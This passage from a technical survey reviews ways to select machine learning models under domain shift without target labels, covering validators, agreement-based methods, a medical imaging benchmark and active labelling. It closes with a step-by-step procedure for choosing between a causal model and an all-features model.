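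The method assumes that, within the overlap, h disagrees with the true labels no more in the target than in the source. A new eligibility rule for food stamps could violate this assumption. When the labelling functions differ, the paper's general theorem adds λ back.

### Other ways to rank candidates

*Importance-weighted validation* estimates each candidate's target error by weighting its mistakes on held-out source data by the density ratio. It assumes overlap and covariate shift, and Breitholtz and Johansson note that no statistical test can verify covariate shift. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proposed a variant, *deep embedded validation*, which computes the ratio from the network's learned features, so covariate shift must hold for those features. The variant also reduces sampling error by using the fact that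 the true average weight is 1. If the weights in a sample average 1.2, the sample contains too many target-like inputs, and the method corrects the estimate.

#### The balancing principle

Zellinger, Shepeleva and colleagues (2021), in *The balancing principle for parameter choice in distance-regularized domain adaptation*, avoid both assumptions but address a narrower problem. Some training methods penalise the distance between source and target features, and the user has to choose the strength of the penalty. The procedure is:

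1. Train a series of models with increasing penalties, starting from zero.
2. Estimate the distance D that remains for each model.
3. Keep a model if its rate of disagreement with every earlier model j on target inputs is at most D_j(2 + 2B/D₀). Here D₀ is the distance without a penalty, and B is an upper limit on the source error plus λ.
4. Choose the kept model with the strongest penalty.

Two models close to the truth must also be close to each other, so a large disagreement suggests that the stronger penalty has raised the part of the bound that the user cannot observe.

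The guarantee is loose. Zellinger and colleagues use B = 3. With that value and D₀ = 1, the limit in step 3 is 8D_j, so the test cannot reject anything until some earlier distance is below 0.125. The final bound is more than 12 times the distance at the ideal penalty, so it is vacuous unless that distance is below about 0.08.

The method still chose well in practice. The table gives average target errors for an artificial dataset of half-moons and for Amazon reviews.

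| Selection method | Half-moons | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 20% | 28% |
| Importance-weighted validation | 19% | 26% |
| Deep embedded validation | 23% | 27% |
| Balancing principle | 16% | 23% |
| Best choice in hindsight | 15% | 22% |

On a third dataset, which contained images, the balancing principle was only competitive with the alternatives. It also cannot compare a causal model with an all-features model, because it chooses only among penalties for one training method.

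#### Combining candidates

Dinu, Holzleitner and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing Parameter Choice Issues in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Aggregation*, combine all the candidate models into a weighted sum. The weights depend on how similar the candidates' predictions are on target inputs and how well each candidate fits the source labels after density-ratio weighting. Under covariate shift and a bounded density ratio, the combination's excess squared error in large samples is at most about twice that of the best possible combination. The proof does not account for errors in the estimated density ratio.

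The combination did better than both validation methods on all seven datasets. Simple heuristics such as majority voting also did better than both validation methods on at least five of the seven. Estimated density ratios therefore seem to be a poor basis for choosing a model, even though the theory behind them is sound.

#### Agreement between models

On many benchmarks, a model's target accuracy is almost a linear function of its source accuracy when both are on the *probit* scale, which stretches percentages near 0 and 100. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found that nearly the same line relates how often two neural networks agree on source data to how often they agree on target data. Measuring agreement takes no labels, so a user can fit the line to pairs of networks and use it to predict a network's target accuracy from its source accuracy. For satellite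 images, at a source accuracy of 60%, the line fitted to agreement predicts a target accuracy of 54.8%, and the line fitted to the true accuracies predicts 53.1%.

Where the lines fitted well, the predictions were off by an average of 2 points or less. Selection is easy in these cases, because the network with the highest source accuracy should also have about the highest target accuracy.

A poorly fitting agreement line is a useful warning that the method may be unreliable. The line explained more than 97% of the variation on six of the eight main datasets, but only 42% for wildlife photographs and 23% for the tumour slides. Accuracy did not follow a line closely on those two datasets either.

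However, the two lines matched only for neural networks, not for linear models or random forests, so the method is doubtful for most tabular data. A line fitted to networks that use all the features might also not fit a causal model.

*Learning from imperfect quantum data via unsupervised domain adaptation with classical shadows* (2026) uses *ensemble-based validation*, which averages the candidate models' predicted probabilities on target inputs and selects the candidate that agrees most with the average. This works if the candidates tend to make different mistakes. If nine candidates rely on the printed mark on an X-ray and one does not, the rule will probably reject that one, even at a hospital that prints no marks.

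#### Held-out domains

A user with data from several hospitals can hold out each hospital in turn, train on the rest, and see which kind of model does best on the held-out hospital. This assumes that the target differs from the sources in roughly the way the sources differ from one another. In the intensive-care study of anchor regression, this approach worked for similar databases but gave too little protection for the most unusual ones.

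Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, review evidence that accuracy on one distribution may correlate strongly, not at all, or even negatively with accuracy on another. They conclude that selecting a model with validation data from a different distribution is not reliable in general. On four tasks from the WILDS benchmark, including the tumour slides, selecting with the benchmark's own validation data lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point.

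### Where label-free selection stands

The largest recent test in medicine is by Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *How Far from Clinical Deployment*. They trained more than 80,000 models with ten adaptation algorithms for 11 shifts between sets of brain scans, chest X-rays or eye images. They then applied 13 *validators*, which are methods for scoring a model without target labels, including importance-weighted validation and deep embedded validation.

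No validator was consistently reliable. For one transfer between eye-imaging techniques, a validator's scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with target accuracy among models from one algorithm and −0.42 among models from another. Comparing models across algorithms was even harder. For one pair of brain-scan datasets, ranking by source error had a correlation of 0.57 with target accuracy within an algorithm, but −0.04 when Xiong and colleagues pooled the top-scoring models from all the algorithms. A causal model and an all-features model are also different kinds of model, so the pooled result is more relevant to choosing between them.

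The table gives balanced accuracy on the target, averaged over the 11 shifts.

| How the model was chosen | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best validator for each shift, known only in hindsight | 78.2% |
| Average prediction of the models that all validators selected | 78.0% |
| Labels for 5 brain scans, or 1% of the other images | 74.8% |
| Labels for 25 brain scans, or 5% of the other images | 79.5% |
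| Best model available | 84.5% |

The gap of about 6 points between the first and last rows probably exaggerates the loss. The best available model was chosen from more than a thousand by its accuracy on the same images used to report that accuracy. The brain-scan tasks had only about 100 of these images, so luck must have helped it. But luck is a less convincing explanation for the largest gap, 10.6 points, which occurred on a bigger collection of children's X-rays.

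Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, propose a remedy based on agreement between models. They use each of several label-free validators to pick one model from every algorithm, then combine the chosen models' predictions into a reference prediction for each target image. Selecting by agreement with this reference worked better than using individual validators across seven shifts in brain scans and chest X-rays. Errors shared by most of the chosen models would still bias the selection.

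### What a few labels buy

Two models' errors can differ only where their answers differ, so that is where labels are most useful. Suppose two binary classifiers disagree on 20% of target inputs. Exactly one of them is right about each of these inputs. If A is right on a share q of them, its error is lower than B's by

0.2 × (2q − 1)

Labelling 100 randomly chosen disagreements estimates this difference to within about 4 percentage points, with 95% confidence. If A is right on 65 of them, its error is about 6 points lower, with an interval of roughly 2 to 10 points. Labelling 100 inputs drawn from the whole target would include only about 20 disagreements and give a margin of 9 points. Reducing that margin to 4 points would take about 500 labels.

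This comparison is valid under any kind of shift, including a change in the label mechanism, if the labels are correct and the inputs are a random sample of the target inputs on which the two models disagree. It can certify a choice that the bounds could not. It does not estimate either model's error, because both models may be wrong on inputs where they agree.

Smaller differences between models take more labels to detect. In the example with X₁ and X₂, the two models disagree on 40% of target inputs, and the causal model is right on 56% of those, which makes it 5 points more accurate overall. Reducing the margin of error to the size of that difference takes about 240 labels on inputs where the models disagree.

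A user with many candidate models can choose which inputs to label. CODA, a method by Kay and colleagues, first treats the candidates' combined prediction for each input as a provisional label. It uses these labels to estimate how often each model confuses one class with another and how likely each model is to be the best. It then requests the label expected to most reduce uncertainty about which model is best, updates its estimates, and repeats. Across 26 tasks, CODA found a model within one percentage point of the best more than half the time with fewer than 25 labels, and more than 80% of the time with fewer than 100.

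CODA did badly on some binary tasks with unbalanced classes. In one language task, it selected a model that gave the same answer to every input. Over the first 100 labels on the tumour slides, the model it selected was on average about 2.9 points worse than the best model, compared with 1.8 points when the researchers chose inputs at random. For two candidates, labelling a random sample of the inputs on which they disagree is simpler and gives a standard confidence interval.

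### A procedure for choosing between a causal and an all-features model

1. **Measure source error.** Use held-out data and the loss that matters in practice. If there are several source settings, leave out each one in turn. If the better model changes from one left-out setting to the next, source performance is a poor guide to the target.

2. **Count disagreements on unlabelled target inputs.** If the models rarely disagree, choose the cheaper one and stop. A high rate means that the choice could matter a lot, but does not show which model is better.

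3. **Write down what is likely to change, and where it acts on the causal graph.** A change in how the label produces its effects, such as a new diagnostic test, is a reason to prefer the causal model. A change in how common the causes are is not. This reasoning fails if the causal model lacks an important cause or if a hidden confounder may have shifted. Without a specific reason to distrust an effect of the label, start from the all-features model, which did best in the comparison on 16 real tasks.

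4. **Check overlap, then compare weighted source errors.** Skip this step if step 3 gives a reason to doubt covariate shift. The comparison is unreliable if a domain classifier separates source from target almost perfectly, or if a handful of source examples carry most of the weight.

5. **Compute the disagreement discrepancy for both models, using the same class of critics.** A high bound is a reason for caution, but a lower bound for one model does not establish that it is better. Disregard the result for domain-adversarial features. Be wary too if the critic is slow to learn to agree with the model on source inputs, which Rosenfeld and Garg observed around the point where their bounds became invalid.

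6. **Label about 100 random disagreements from the target.** If the interval for the difference includes zero, label more or treat the models as tied. A user who cannot get any labels has to rely mainly on step 3, and should record the choice as a judgement about what will change.

7. **Label a random sample of all target inputs to estimate the chosen model's error.** With 100 labels and an error near 20%, the margin is about ±8 points. If the error is too high for the intended use, winning the comparison is not a reason to deploy the model, and the next step is to collect target data for retraining.
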